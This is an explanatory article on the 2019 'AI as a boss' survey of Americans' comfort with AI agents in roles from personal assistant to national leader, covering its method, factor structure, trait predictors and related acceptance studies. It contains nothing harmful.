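# "AI as a boss?": a 2019 US survey of comfort with AI in roles of power and as a peer

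## How the survey was made, and how people rated AI in eight roles

*AI as a boss* is a study of how comfortable people in the United States would be with artificial intelligence (AI) in roles with different amounts of power, from personal assistant to leader of the country. Kate Mays, Yiming Lei, Rebecca Giovanetti and James Katz published it online in the journal *AI & Society* in July 2021. The survey company Qualtrics collected the answers from 2,254 adults in February and March 2019, more than three and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In early 2019, most people who talked to an AI were talking to Alexa or Siri.

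Mays was then a doctoral student at Boston University. Her curriculum vitae (Mays, 2024) lists a research assistantship with Katz from 2017 to 2020 and several related papers on how people see robots. Katz founded the university's Division of Emerging Media Studies, according to Boston University's page *James Katz*. The group works in human–machine communication, a young branch of communication research that studies people talking with machines rather than with each other through machines.

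The standard way to predict whether people will take up a new technology is to ask how useful and how easy to use they find it. Mays and colleagues thought this suited AI poorly, because people choose whether to buy a phone but may have no say over software that an employer or a court runs in the background. So they asked about comfort rather than intended use. They wanted to know how people picture an AI agent, whether comfort depends on the agent's role, and which personal traits are associated with comfort.

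### Rank as a reason for discomfort

The survey's researchers had reason to think the role would matter. Robotics researchers use the term "power distance" for the gap in rank between a person and a machine, on the idea that people judge a machine partly by whether it ranks above, beside or below them. The survey's use of the term comes from *How social distance shapes human–robot interaction* (Kim and Mutlu, 2014). In one of that paper's experiments, 32 people played a card-matching game with a humanlike robot, which acted as either a supervisor or a subordinate and stood either close by or farther away. People enjoyed the game more when the supervisor robot was close and when the subordinate robot was distant. The effect of rank therefore depended on how close the robot stood, and the result doesn't show that people simply dislike a robot boss.

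In an older experiment, *Whose Job Is It Anyway* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004), people sorted parts with a human, a humanlike robot or a machine-like robot, who acted as their supervisor, peer or subordinate. Each of the nine combinations had 32 or 33 people. The researchers expected people to rely more on a robot supervisor but found no such effect. However, on seven-point scales, people gave robot supervisors less credit for the work (4.08, against 4.39 for robot peers and 4.47 for robot subordinates) and more blame for mistakes (3.83, against 3.07 and 3.13).

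Among the human partners in the same experiment, supervisors also got the least credit and the most blame, though the differences in blame were smaller. Hinds and colleagues likened the pattern to the comic strip *Dilbert*, with its undeserving boss, and noted that the task gave the supervisor no chance to show special skill. Some of the apparent resistance to robot bosses may therefore be resistance to bosses in general. The 2019 survey cannot separate the two because nobody in it rated humans in the same roles.

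### The wording and the list of roles

Every respondent first read the same definition of AI agents as "smart computers that put into action decisions that they make by themselves." Respondents then imagined such an agent in eight roles, such as "An AI agent as the leader of your country," and rated their comfort with each on a five-point scale from "not comfortable at all" to "very comfortable."

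The definition is short and easy to follow, but it is not neutral. It gives no examples and describes AI only as smart and as acting on its own decisions. *General attitudes toward AI*, part of a US survey report from January 2019, also mentions tasks and decisions carried out without explicit human instructions in its definition, but each respondent also saw five current uses of AI, drawn at random from a list of 14 that included translation and the diagnosis of disease. Someone thinking of translation software is probably answering a different question from someone who has just read about computers that carry out their own decisions. The definition also doesn't fit some of the roles well, since a work advisor ordinarily suggests things and leaves the decision to someone else.

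Mays and colleagues adapted the list of roles from market research. In October 2016 the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson surveyed 7,138 people aged 15 to 69 in 14 large cities, including Chicago, New York, Shanghai and Johannesburg, and published the results as *10 Hot Consumer Trends 2017* (2016). The respondents were early adopters who made heavy use of products such as smart watches and virtual reality headsets. Ericsson estimated that they represented only 27 million of the more than 200 million people living in those cities. At work, 35% wanted an AI advisor and 24% did not. Almost one in four wanted an AI as leader of a company, while more than two in five were against it. In its press release, Ericsson (2016) added that one in four would like an AI as their manager.

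The Ericsson list had five items: leader of the country, leader of a company, manager, advisor at work, and "upload your mind and become an AI yourself." Almost a third of the early adopters liked the last idea. In a pretest, the mind-upload item made people doubt that the survey was serious, so Mays and colleagues dropped it. They added a town mayor, a co-worker, a personal assistant and a therapist. They did not include a judge or a caregiver, although they mention software that recommends criminal sentences as an example of AI with real power. The roles of judge and caregiver both matter a good deal to any argument about where people will accept AI.

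### What people answered

Most respondents were uncomfortable with most of the roles. At least 70% were uncomfortable with an AI as country leader, mayor, company leader or manager. The figure was 58% for a work advisor and 47% for a co-worker. Only the personal assistant had more people comfortable than uncomfortable, 39% to 36%, with about a quarter in the middle. Mays and colleagues say the assistant comes out ahead "just barely." Even in a purely random sample of this size, chance could produce a three-point gap, so it is safer to call the result for the assistant a tie.

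These percentages combine "not comfortable at all" and "somewhat uncomfortable." They show how many people were at least somewhat uncomfortable with an AI manager, but not how many would refuse one.

The more power a role carried, the fewer people were comfortable with an AI in it. But power doesn't fully explain the discomfort. A majority were uncomfortable with an AI as a work advisor, which has no authority over anyone, and more than a third were uncomfortable with one as an assistant, which takes orders. Many people seem to be uncomfortable with AI agents in any role, and more so when the role has power.

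Ericsson's early adopters leaned the opposite way from the 2019 respondents on having an AI advisor, but this doesn't show that attitudes changed between 2016 and 2019. The earlier survey asked technology enthusiasts in 14 cities around the world what they were willing to have, while the later one asked a broad range of Americans what they were comfortable with. In both surveys, an AI advisor was more welcome than an AI company leader.

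### One attitude or two?

The eight questions may measure fewer than eight separate opinions, since a person who is comfortable with an AI mayor is probably comfortable with an AI company leader too. Factor analysis uses the correlations between answers to find a small number of underlying attitudes, called factors, that could have produced them. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation in the answers it explains. The unit is the variation in one question's answers, so the eigenvalues for eight questions add up to eight.

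Mays and colleagues found a first factor with an eigenvalue of 5.77 (72% of the total) and a second with an eigenvalue of 1.04 (13%). They then looked at the loadings, which measure how strongly each question is related to one factor after accounting for the other.

| Role | Item from | Uncomfortable | Factor | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country leader | Ericsson | at least 70% | power | 0.95 |
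| Town mayor | added | at least 70% | power | 0.97 |
| Company leader | Ericsson | at least 70% | power | 0.95 |
| Work manager | Ericsson | at least 70% | power | 0.86 |
| Therapist | added | shown only in a chart | peer (left out) | 0.47 |
| Work advisor | Ericsson | 58% | peer | 0.57 |
| Co-worker | added | 47% | peer | 0.84 |
| Personal assistant | added | 36% | peer | 0.88 |

Ratings of the top four roles were very closely correlated. Mays and colleagues averaged them into a score for AI in power, which had an internal consistency of 0.97, where 1 means that the items rise and fall together exactly. Evidently people hardly distinguished between an AI running their town and one running the country. The ratings for co-worker, assistant and advisor formed the score for AI as a peer, with a consistency of 0.87. "Peer" is a slightly loose term, since an assistant ranks below the person it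 serves. The therapist did not fit cleanly into either group, and Mays and colleagues left it out of both scores. They suggest that a better scale might need a third dimension, for roles that give an AI some influence over a person without making it anyone's superior.

The abstract describes the result as "two distinct social dimensions," but "distinct" is a strong word for a second factor with an eigenvalue of 1.04. Under a common rule of thumb called the Kaiser criterion, researchers keep any factor with an eigenvalue of at least 1, because a smaller one explains less of the variation in answers than a single question does. The second factor only just qualifies. *Risky Business*, a paper on factor analysis of survey data, criticizes the rule for treating a factor just above 1 as meaningful and one just below it as meaningless, although survey data are far too noisy for such a sharp cutoff.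 *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* adds that sampling error can raise an eigenvalue above 1 even when there is no additional factor, so the rule regularly yields too many factors.

Parallel analysis is a stricter check. A researcher generates random data with the same number of people and questions as the real survey, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the matching one from the random data. Mays and colleagues don't report this test. For eight unrelated questions and 2,254 people, the second random eigenvalue should be roughly 1.06, so their second factor would narrowly fail.

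Some researchers look instead at the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second. In *Use of NON-PARAMETRIC Item Response Theory to develop a shortened version*, a study of a psychiatric rating scale, the researchers treated a set of questions as measuring one thing at ratios of 3.3 and 4.2, but not at 1.9. The ratio in this survey is about 5.5.

Still, the second factor probably reflects something real, because it is much larger than the ones after it. The first factor leaves only 2.23 units for the other seven, and the second accounts for nearly half of that. The remaining six average about 0.2 each. The roles also divide between the first two factors in a way that makes sense.

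A single attitude could produce much the same results. Suppose each person has one general level of ease with AI, and accepting AI at each higher rank takes more of it. Answers about the four top roles would then all crowd at the bottom of the scale, and questions with similarly lopsided answers tend to correlate for that reason alone. So it is at least as fair to describe one general attitude toward AI agents that weakens as the agent's rank rises, with some extra similarity among the four top roles. *AI humanizers, pragmatists, skeptics* (Mays and Novozhilova, 2026) later sorted people instead of roles, dividing 601 respondents into three groups by what they thought AI should be able to do. A person's group helped to predict their enthusiasm for AI across different roles.

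The slope in the ratings holds under either interpretation. But the interpretation affects how much weight to give any contrast between the two scores, including differences in which personal traits are associated with each.

### Who answered, and how

Mays and colleagues describe the sample as representative in their abstract, but it is more precisely a quota sample. Qualtrics recruited paid volunteers online until the group roughly matched the country on gender, age, race, income and education. The sample was 52.6% female and 63.2% white, with an average age of 46.5. In a probability sample, researchers draw people from the population at random, each with a known chance of selection, so they can estimate how far the results are likely to be from the true values. A quota sample doesn't provide the same basis for that estimate, because it is matched to the population only on the chosen traits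 and other traits depend on who signs up. People who fill in online surveys for money are presumably more comfortable with computers than the average American. If that comfort makes AI more welcome, the survey may understate the public's discomfort. Mays and colleagues acknowledge that the recruitment limits how far their results generalize.

Mays and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with the order of the questions. Each person rated all eight roles in sequence. An AI assistant may seem harmless by comparison to someone who has just considered an AI president, which would make the slope steeper than it is. Respondents who repeat their last answer without thinking inflate the correlations, and therefore the first factor. The survey had two attention checks, but those catch only the most careless respondents. Giving different roles to different people would have avoided both problems,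 and the researchers propose that design for later work.

The survey also did not measure what respondents knew about AI. Some people commented that they knew too little about it to have a settled opinion, or that the survey had given them too little information. In early 2019 hardly anyone had worked with a machine like the agent in the definition, and a rating of 1 for an AI manager could have come from a considered objection or from something the respondent remembered from a film.

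## Which personal traits went with comfort

Respondents differed a good deal in how they rated the same role. To find out what sort of person was more comfortable with an AI agent, Mays and colleagues measured a set of personal traits, most of them related to how capable people feel. They then calculated how well the traits predicted the two combined scores, AI in power and AI as a peer. Two of the results conflicted with earlier research on computers, but careless answers from paid online volunteers may partly explain both.

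### The traits

For each trait, people rated several statements from 1 to 5. Locus of control is how far people believe that their own actions, rather than chance or other people, decide what happens to them. The survey measured it with six statements adapted from psychologist Julian Rotter's 1966 scale. A person with a high, or "internal", score agrees that "When I make plans, I am almost certain I can make them work" and disagrees that "I do not have enough control over the direction my life is taking." The average score was 3.54, so the typical respondent leaned towards feeling in control.

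Communication apprehension is anxiety about speaking with others. The survey measured it separately in four settings, with three statements for each:

- groups ("I dislike participating in group discussions")
- meetings ("Generally, I am nervous when I have to participate in a meeting")
- one-to-one talk ("Ordinarily I am very tense and nervous in conversations")
- speeches (parts of the body "feel very tense and rigid")

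Speeches worried people most, with an average of 2.94, and one-to-one talk least, at 2.54.

Two scales dealt with technology. Perceived technology competence measured how easy people said they found technology to use ("I feel technology, in general, is easy to operate"). Robot phobia measured unease about robots and served as a stand-in for anxiety about technology. The paper gives no sample statement for it. The last two scales measured the personality traits of extraversion ("I enjoy meeting new people") and neuroticism, a tendency to worry and be easily upset ("I worry too long after an embarrassing experience").

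### How to read the two models

Mays and colleagues used multiple regression, which finds the weighted sum of the traits that best predicts a score. Each weight, or coefficient, is the predicted difference in comfort between two people who differ by one unit on that trait and match on all the others. For comfort with AI in power, the coefficient for locus of control is −0.47, so someone who scores 4 for internal control should be 0.47 points less comfortable on the five-point scale than a matching person who scores 3. The coefficient for age is −0.004 per year, so someone 30 years older should be only about 0.12 points less comfortable. Even for a 60-year age gap, the predicted difference is only about half as large as for one point of internal control.

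Years and scale points are different units, so the table below uses standardised coefficients (β), which measure everything in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. A β of −0.29 means that someone one standard deviation higher on the trait should be 0.29 standard deviations less comfortable.

The researchers added the traits in four blocks and recorded how much each block raised R², the share of the variation in comfort that the model explains. Coefficients in parentheses are not statistically significant, meaning chance could fairly easily have produced them.

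| Trait | AI in power (β) | AI as a peer (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Gender (women against men) | (−0.04) | −0.08 |
| Income | (−0.02) | (−0.01) |
| Education | (0.01) | (0.04) |
| **Added by demographics** | **4.4%** | **4.6%** |
| Internal locus of control | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Apprehension: groups | (0.03) | (−0.01) |
| Apprehension: meetings | 0.12 | (0.06) |
| Apprehension: one-to-one talk | 0.23 | 0.17 |
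| Apprehension: speeches | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| **Added by general efficacy** | **15.7%** | **4.6%** |
| Technology competence | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Robot phobia | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| **Added by technology efficacy** | **3.2%** | **10.3%** |
| Extraversion | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Neuroticism | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| **Added by personality** | **2.0%** | **0.6%** |
| **Total, adjusted for the number of traits** | **24.9%** | **19.6%** |

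(In the peer model, the paper prints a minus sign before the unstandardised coefficient for speeches. Its β is positive and the text describes it as positive, so the minus sign is almost certainly a misprint.)

An R² of 24.9% is respectable for an attitude survey, but it is too low to predict what a particular person will think. Using all thirteen characteristics to guess a respondent's comfort with AI in power would give a typical error only about 13% smaller than guessing the average every time. For AI as a peer, the error would be about 10% smaller.

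### Which block mattered most

"Efficacy" here means people's belief that they can handle things. General efficacy, the block containing locus of control and communication apprehension, explained the most about comfort with AI in power, while technology efficacy explained the most about comfort with AI as a peer. Mays and colleagues emphasize this contrast, which is plausible because people expect to operate an AI assistant, whereas an AI mayor raises the question of who is in charge.

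The percentages depend partly on the order of the blocks, though, because when two blocks overlap, this method counts the shared part towards the earlier one. General efficacy came before personality, and the two surely overlap, since people who dread conversation tend to be less extraverted and more neurotic. The 2.0% for personality in the power model therefore probably understates its importance. Extraversion and neuroticism have coefficients in that model as large as the one for robot phobia.

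The technology block came third in the peer model, so the order can't explain its lead there. But that lead depends heavily on robot phobia, the only variable the researchers added to the analysis after the fact. The published coefficients and standard errors imply that robot phobia explains about 6 percentage points of the variation in comfort with AI as a peer, beyond what the other traits explain. Without it, the technology block would have added roughly 4 points, about the same as general efficacy.

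Robot phobia is also close to the discomfort it is supposed to predict, so it isn't very informative that people who are uneasy about robots are also uneasy about an AI co-worker. Technology competence is a better test because its questions don't mention AI or robots, and more competent users were modestly more comfortable with AI. Mays and colleagues suggest that competent users understand AI better and rely less on frightening stories about it. But Katz and Halpern (2014) had found that competent users were warier of robots' effects on society.

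The abstract of *AI as a boss* also says that women were less comfortable with AI agents "in various roles." The tables support this only for AI as a peer, where women scored 0.18 points lower than otherwise similar men. For AI in power, the gap was 0.08 points and not statistically significant. Older people were only slightly less comfortable on both scores.

### The two surprises

People who felt in control of their lives (an internal locus of control) were less comfortable with AI, and people who were anxious about speaking (communication apprehension) were more comfortable with it. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. Mays and colleagues cite Coovert and Goldstein (1980), who found that people with an internal locus of control viewed computers more favourably, although later findings were mixed. Other researchers had linked communication apprehension to anxiety about computers.

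To explain the result for locus of control, Mays and colleagues propose that people who are used to controlling their own lives feel threatened by a technology that acts by itself. This fits the results fairly well, since the coefficient is twice as large for AI in power as for AI as a peer, and a manager or mayor can overrule people in a way that an assistant can't. The survey's definition of AI may have strengthened the effect, because all respondents were told that AI agents carry out their own decisions.

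Their explanation for communication apprehension is more tentative. Perhaps people who find conversation stressful find an AI easier to deal with because they don't regard it as a substitute for a human. That would predict the strongest effect for the co-worker and the assistant, which a person would talk to every day, but apprehension mattered more for AI in power. Fear of giving speeches had the largest of the four coefficients, and it's hard to see why that fear would make someone want an AI as leader of the country. A nervous employee might prefer an AI manager to a human who judges them, but the power score also includes three leaders whom most people never speak to.

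### Could overlapping traits explain them?

When traits overlap, a regression coefficient can differ a lot from the simple correlation between a trait and comfort. With two traits, the formula is:

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each trait with comfort, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the traits. Suppose apprehension correlates with comfort at 0.10, neuroticism doesn't correlate with comfort, and the two traits correlate with each other at 0.60. The formula then gives apprehension a β of 0.16 and neuroticism a β of −0.09. Neuroticism looks like a source of discomfort even though neurotic people in this example are as comfortable as everyone else.

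Something similar may have happened with the personality results. Anxious speakers were more comfortable, but so were extraverted people and people low in neuroticism, although anxious speakers usually have neither trait. The paper gives no table of simple correlations, so readers can't check whether neurotic people were less comfortable overall or only when compared with equally anxious speakers.

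Overlap is a weaker explanation for the two surprising results, those for locus of control and apprehension. These two measures entered the power model before the personality traits, after only demographics, and added 15.7 percentage points. The two results are also compatible, because people who feel in control usually have less fear of speaking. If people who feel in control are less comfortable with AI, people who fear speaking should be more comfortable with it.

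### Could careless answers explain them?

Some people join online panels for the payment and don't read the questions. In March and April 2019, at about the same time as the survey for *AI as a boss*, the Pew Research Center ran more than 60,000 interviews to measure how common such people were. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, found that 4% to 7% of respondents were bogus in samples of people who had signed themselves up, compared with 1% in panels recruited from randomly chosen home addresses. They called respondents bogus if they took the survey more than once, lived abroad, gave several irrelevant written answers, or approved of everything.

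Bogus respondents favoured positive answers rather than answering at random. Of these respondents, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, and 84% approved of the health care law known as Obamacare. Attention checks did little to stop them, since 84% passed one that told people to choose "Silver" if they were paying attention. The two checks in *AI as a boss* probably removed only some of these people.

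Such answers can distort correlations. According to *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure*, random answers tend to weaken them, while giving the same answer to everything can inflate them. *Careless Responding*, an article on spurious findings in psychology, warns that researchers who leave careless participants in their data often get false or exaggerated results.

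The survey on AI was especially vulnerable to this problem because most honest answers about AI in power were at the bottom of the scale. Anyone who ticked "somewhat comfortable" without reading would look like an AI enthusiast. The locus of control scale mixes statements worded in opposite directions, so the same person would agree with both kinds and score near 3, below the average of 3.54. That person would also score as very anxious on the apprehension scales, where the published statements all describe anxiety. Agreeing without reading would therefore make people who welcome AI look as if they are anxious and feel little control, which is what the survey found.

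A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 6% of respondents answer 4 to every statement, honest respondents average 2 on AI in power, and honest comfort has nothing to do with either trait. If the standard deviation of the power score is about 1.1, which is roughly what the published coefficients imply, the sample will still show these correlations with comfort:

| Trait | If 6% always answer 4 | If 6% always answer 5 | Survey's β |
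|---|---|---|---|
| Internal locus of control | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Apprehension: speeches | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Apprehension: one-to-one talk | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The comparison is only approximate because a simple correlation and a β are different measures. A few yes-sayers could have produced most or all of the result for apprehension, but they are very unlikely to have produced more than half of the result for locus of control. Both surprising results were indeed weaker in the peer model, where yes-sayers would stand out less because honest ratings were higher.

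The negative relationship between robot phobia and comfort with AI looks more reliable. If the robot phobia statements express unease, people who tend to agree with any statement would score as both afraid of robots and comfortable with AI, which would hide that relationship. The small age difference is more doubtful, because bogus respondents often claim to be young.

Some evidence suggests that careless answers were common in this survey. After the questions on AI, 842 people added an optional comment, and the researchers discarded 360 of those comments as off-topic or nonsense. Some of those 360 people may still have answered the rating questions carefully and typed something irrelevant only because they had nothing to add.

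Careless answers can weaken a relationship as well as exaggerate it. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave a paper questionnaire to 1,112 Turkish students, 126 of whom didn't choose a particular answer when instructed to. Correlations between related attitudes became slightly stronger without those students. But the students filled in the forms in class and weren't paid, so they had less reason than a paid volunteer to agree with everything.

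Better screening could have settled the matter. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a November 2024 Pew survey that asked 11,114 self-selected adults about things almost nobody has done. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station. Removing everyone who claimed at least one of these experiences cut the share who answered yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions from 7% to 1%. *AI as a boss* had no such screening questions, but its data are available on request, so other researchers could at least rerun the models without people who gave the same answer throughout or wrote nonsense in the comment box.

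### Whether other studies found the same traits

In 2020, Mantello, Ho and colleagues surveyed 1,015 students at an international university in Japan for *My Boss the Computer* (2021). The questions covered software that screens job applicants and measures employees' performance, including software that tries to read emotions. Of these students, 52% had a negative view. Business students and those from richer families were more positive, as were students who said they knew more about AI, which loosely matches the result for technology competence in the US survey.

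Before any adjustment, 56% of men and 42% of women were at or above the middle of the attitude scale. After the researchers accounted for familiarity with AI and other differences, the gap shrank to 0.09 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of uncertainty that included zero. Men had rated themselves as more familiar with AI, so some of the initial gap may reflect a difference in confidence about technology. The students were judging tools that a human manager would use, rather than an AI in charge.

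The result for locus of control has not held up well elsewhere. *From Locus of Control to Fear* (Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 1,849 young adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine gave in July 2023. They said how afraid they were of "Robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions," which is close to the US survey's definition of an AI agent. Fear had essentially no correlation with internal control (0.04) and a weak positive correlation with belief in control by fate or other people (0.11). In the US survey, by contrast, people who felt less in control were more comfortable. The paper also cites earlier work in which people with an internal locus of control trusted AI more.

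The internal control scale given to the young Arab adults had only two statements and a low reliability of 0.62, which would weaken any correlation. Correcting for that raises the correlation only to about 0.05. Fear is not quite the opposite of comfort, and these respondents may differ from Americans in how they think about fate and control. But they were unpaid, so they had no financial reason to rush, and the American result did not appear among them. That makes careless answering a more credible explanation for part of that result.

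Recent studies of personality agree only in part. In Japan, *GAAIS-J* (2025) reported that more extraverted people were very slightly more positive about AI (a correlation of 0.09) and more neurotic people were less positive (−0.17), the same directions as in the US survey. Openness and conscientiousness, which *AI as a boss* did not measure, each had a correlation of 0.30 with positive attitudes. *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (2026) found no link with extraversion among 253 Chinese medical students. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* (2026) also found no such link, though more neurotic students worried more about privacy and security.

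*How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants* (2026) includes a review of studies of this kind. Almost all of them linked at least one of the five standard personality traits to people's views of AI tools, but the traits varied from study to study, so the evidence for any particular trait is weak. A researcher who tests five unrelated traits at the usual 5% threshold has about a 23% chance of finding at least one link by chance, and more if there are several measures of opinion. The strength of the links also varied. In one study personality explained 11% to 14% of the variation, while in another extraversion alone had correlations of 0.56 to 0.71 with attitudes to ChatGPT.

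## The reasons people give for accepting or refusing AI in a role

*AI as a boss* bases its account of why people were uncomfortable with AI on an optional comment box, where respondents could write anything they liked about the topic. In all, 842 people (37% of the sample) wrote something. The researchers read the 482 usable comments in several rounds and drew the themes from what people had written.

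### What people wrote

Many comments listed human qualities that AI lacks, such as judgement, common sense, morals and wisdom. Some people wrote that an AI has no life experience or "human touch", or cannot feel empathy and compassion, and would therefore make a poor leader, therapist or mentor. One person disliked the idea of AI "having any authority" in business, schools or government because it can't feel human emotions.

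People mostly credited AI with the strengths of a computer: calculation, translation, time management and objectivity. They thought it suited "routine tasks" and "non-feeling" jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of 844 tasks in US occupations, also found that workers welcomed automation of some tasks, particularly to free time for more valuable work. A few commenters in the 2019 survey wanted AI to take over the military, the police or government because they distrusted the people in charge.

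Not everyone wants objectivity, though. Mays and colleagues cite earlier customer service research in which people preferred dealing with a human because they hoped to persuade that person. An AI manager that applies the same rules to everyone might appeal to someone who has had a biased boss but put off someone who is good at getting exceptions.

Other comments expressed uncertainty. Some people thought the technology was too immature for most of the roles and said they would be more open to it if it improved. Others needed time to get used to the idea. Some worried less about AI than about the people behind it, such as biased programmers, companies chasing profit, and hackers. Several of these concerns led people to call for safeguards and regulation.

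The most hostile comments rejected AI agents altogether. One person called AI "highly dangerous to the future of humanity", and another thought putting it in power "makes all the sci-fi horror stories come true." Others objected to replacing human workers at all, including one who refused to use self-checkout machines because they had replaced a person's job.

People who didn't reject AI agents outright typically thought that AI should advise people but leave the decisions to them. One commenter wrote, "AI should only be used as an advisory not the final decision maker." This is hard to reconcile with the ratings, in which 58% were uncomfortable with an AI work advisor. The people who wrote such comments may have been more favourable to AI than the rest. They were also describing software that offers options, whereas the survey defined an AI agent as a computer that carries out its own decisions.

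The comments show a range of reasons but not how common each one is. Mays and colleagues give no counts for the themes, and respondents chose whether to comment, so people with strong feelings are probably overrepresented. The commenters had also just imagined an AI running the country, which may have brought science fiction to mind. The researchers couldn't ask follow-up questions, and they use the comments mainly to illustrate the ratings.

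### Would better AI change people's minds?

Progress in AI could answer some of these objections but would leave others untouched or make them stronger:

| Objection in the comments | Likely effect of better AI |
|---|---|
| The technology is too immature | Removes it |
| AI lacks judgement and common sense | Could remove it |
| AI lacks feeling and life experience | Uncertain: some people may want a human whatever the AI can do |
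| Biased, greedy or malicious people control it | Little, because the problem is the people |
| AI takes people's jobs | Probably makes it stronger |
| AI threatens humanity | Could make it stronger |

In *Performance or Principle*, a working paper from October 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure the difference by surveying 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each person rated a sample of the occupations twice, first with current AI and then with an imagined AI that does the job better and more cheaply than humans. Another scale measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits.

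With current AI, the public supported automating 30% of occupations. With better and cheaper AI, the figure rose to 58%. About 12% of occupations remained off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. A blog post that reproduces the paper's abstract, *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), lists some of the repugnance scores on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Occupation | Repugnance |
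|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Therapists for couples and families | 5.64 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is about performance and will fade as AI improves. Their figures support this only in part. People would accept automation in 58% of occupations and find it repugnant in 12%. In the remaining 30%, they didn't find automation repugnant but didn't support it even with an AI that outperforms humans. These jobs include nuclear reactor operators and bakers. Perhaps people doubted that an AI could be safer in a reactor, or were thinking of the bakers who would lose their work.

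The design may also exaggerate how easily people would change their minds. Because the same people rated both scenarios, anyone who had objected to AI's current flaws would look inconsistent if they still objected once the flaws were gone. The 23,570 ratings average ten per person but only about 25 per occupation, so the overall percentages are more reliable than the score for any particular job. Riley himself warns that people may feel differently once automation happens, according to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Shanghai university's repost of a Harvard Business School article. It also reports that 94% favoured using current AI to assist human workers, which fits the 2019 comments about AI as an advisor.

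Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, recruited 197 people online and gave each of them five possible uses of AI, either in jobs or for personal health. Participants said whether someone should develop the AI, why, and what would change their mind. The researchers used a language model to sort the answers into cost-benefit reasons, such as saving time, and rule-based reasons, such as the belief that a human ought to do the job. They checked the model's labels against 100 hand-labelled answers.

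About 83% of respondents favoured developing an AI for IT support, compared with 52% for an AI lawyer and 38% for an AI elementary school teacher. Rule-based reasons were most common for the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%). People who gave such reasons were more likely to reject a use and were more confident in their answer. That doesn't prove the rules caused the rejection, because people may decide first and look for a rule afterwards.

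People who weigh costs and benefits don't always favour better AI. For AI in jobs, 51% of the conditions that would change people's minds concerned effects on society, while 46% concerned how well the AI worked. One participant would turn against an AI lawyer if "it puts too many human lawyers out of work", which is more likely if the AI is good.

Almost everyone in this study named a condition that would change their mind, but the form asked them to name one by completing a sentence. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a pair of studies covering four uses of AI, most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would oppose it even if it proved beneficial. Both results can hold because a condition need not be a benefit. Someone might accept an AI teacher that works alongside human teachers but reject one that replaces them, even if exam results improved.

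### Judges, care workers and managers

A much larger survey, *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, builds on the complaint that AI lacks the human qualities a job needs. Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants first rated how much each job requires eight traits: warmth, sincerity, tolerance, fairness, competence, determination, intelligence and imagination. After watching a one-minute video about AI, they rated how much AI "at its full potential" could have these traits. Finally, they rated their fear of AI in each job from 0 to 100.

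Missing human traits explain only part of people's fear of AI in these jobs. For each person and job, the researchers counted how many of the eight requirements the person thought AI could meet. Each additional requirement went with about one point less fear, so someone who thought AI could meet every requirement for a judge would be only about eight points less afraid than someone who thought it could meet none. The count explained 0.4% of the variation in individual answers but 40% of the variation in average fear across countries and jobs, partly because averaging removes many differences between people. The second figure fell to 15% when the researchers allowed for some jobs causing more fear in general.

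Average fear was above 64 in the United States, among the highest with India and Saudi Arabia, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. AI judges caused the most or second-most fear in all 20 countries. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* reports that American fear was especially high for judges and doctors, and suggests that it was lower for managers and care workers. Dong and colleagues show the US scores for those two jobs in a chart but don't give the figures. They also warn that asking only about fear may have raised the scores.

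Counting traits substantially underestimated the fear of AI judges, so people must have had other concerns about them. The Max Planck Society points to fairness, transparency and moral judgement. It also suggests that AI journalists caused little fear because readers can decide what to do with the news but have little choice about a court's decision. Dong and colleagues did not test that explanation, but it fits the 2019 ratings, in which people were least comfortable with an AI that could overrule them. The high repugnance score for administrative law judges suggests that better performance alone would not make AI judges acceptable.

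Power can't explain the resistance to AI in caring jobs. A childcare worker has no authority over other adults, yet the job had almost the highest repugnance score in Friis and Riley's study. The Max Planck Society attributes the strong fear of AI care workers in some countries to AI's lack of empathy. Better AI might overcome this objection if people only want a carer to behave kindly, but not if they want one who has feelings. The therapist role in the 2019 survey may have raised concerns about both power and empathy, and its ratings didn't fit neatly with those of either the powerful roles or the peers.

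An earlier study by Dong and two colleagues found initial signs that people react worse to AI managers than to AI co-workers or tools, especially in tasks such as empathetic listening. But Dong and colleagues also cite US research in which people thought a manager must be competent but need not be warm. If that is right, a lack of warmth should matter less for an AI manager than for an AI doctor, and the discomfort with AI managers in 2019 probably had more to do with their authority.

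### Autonomy and accountability

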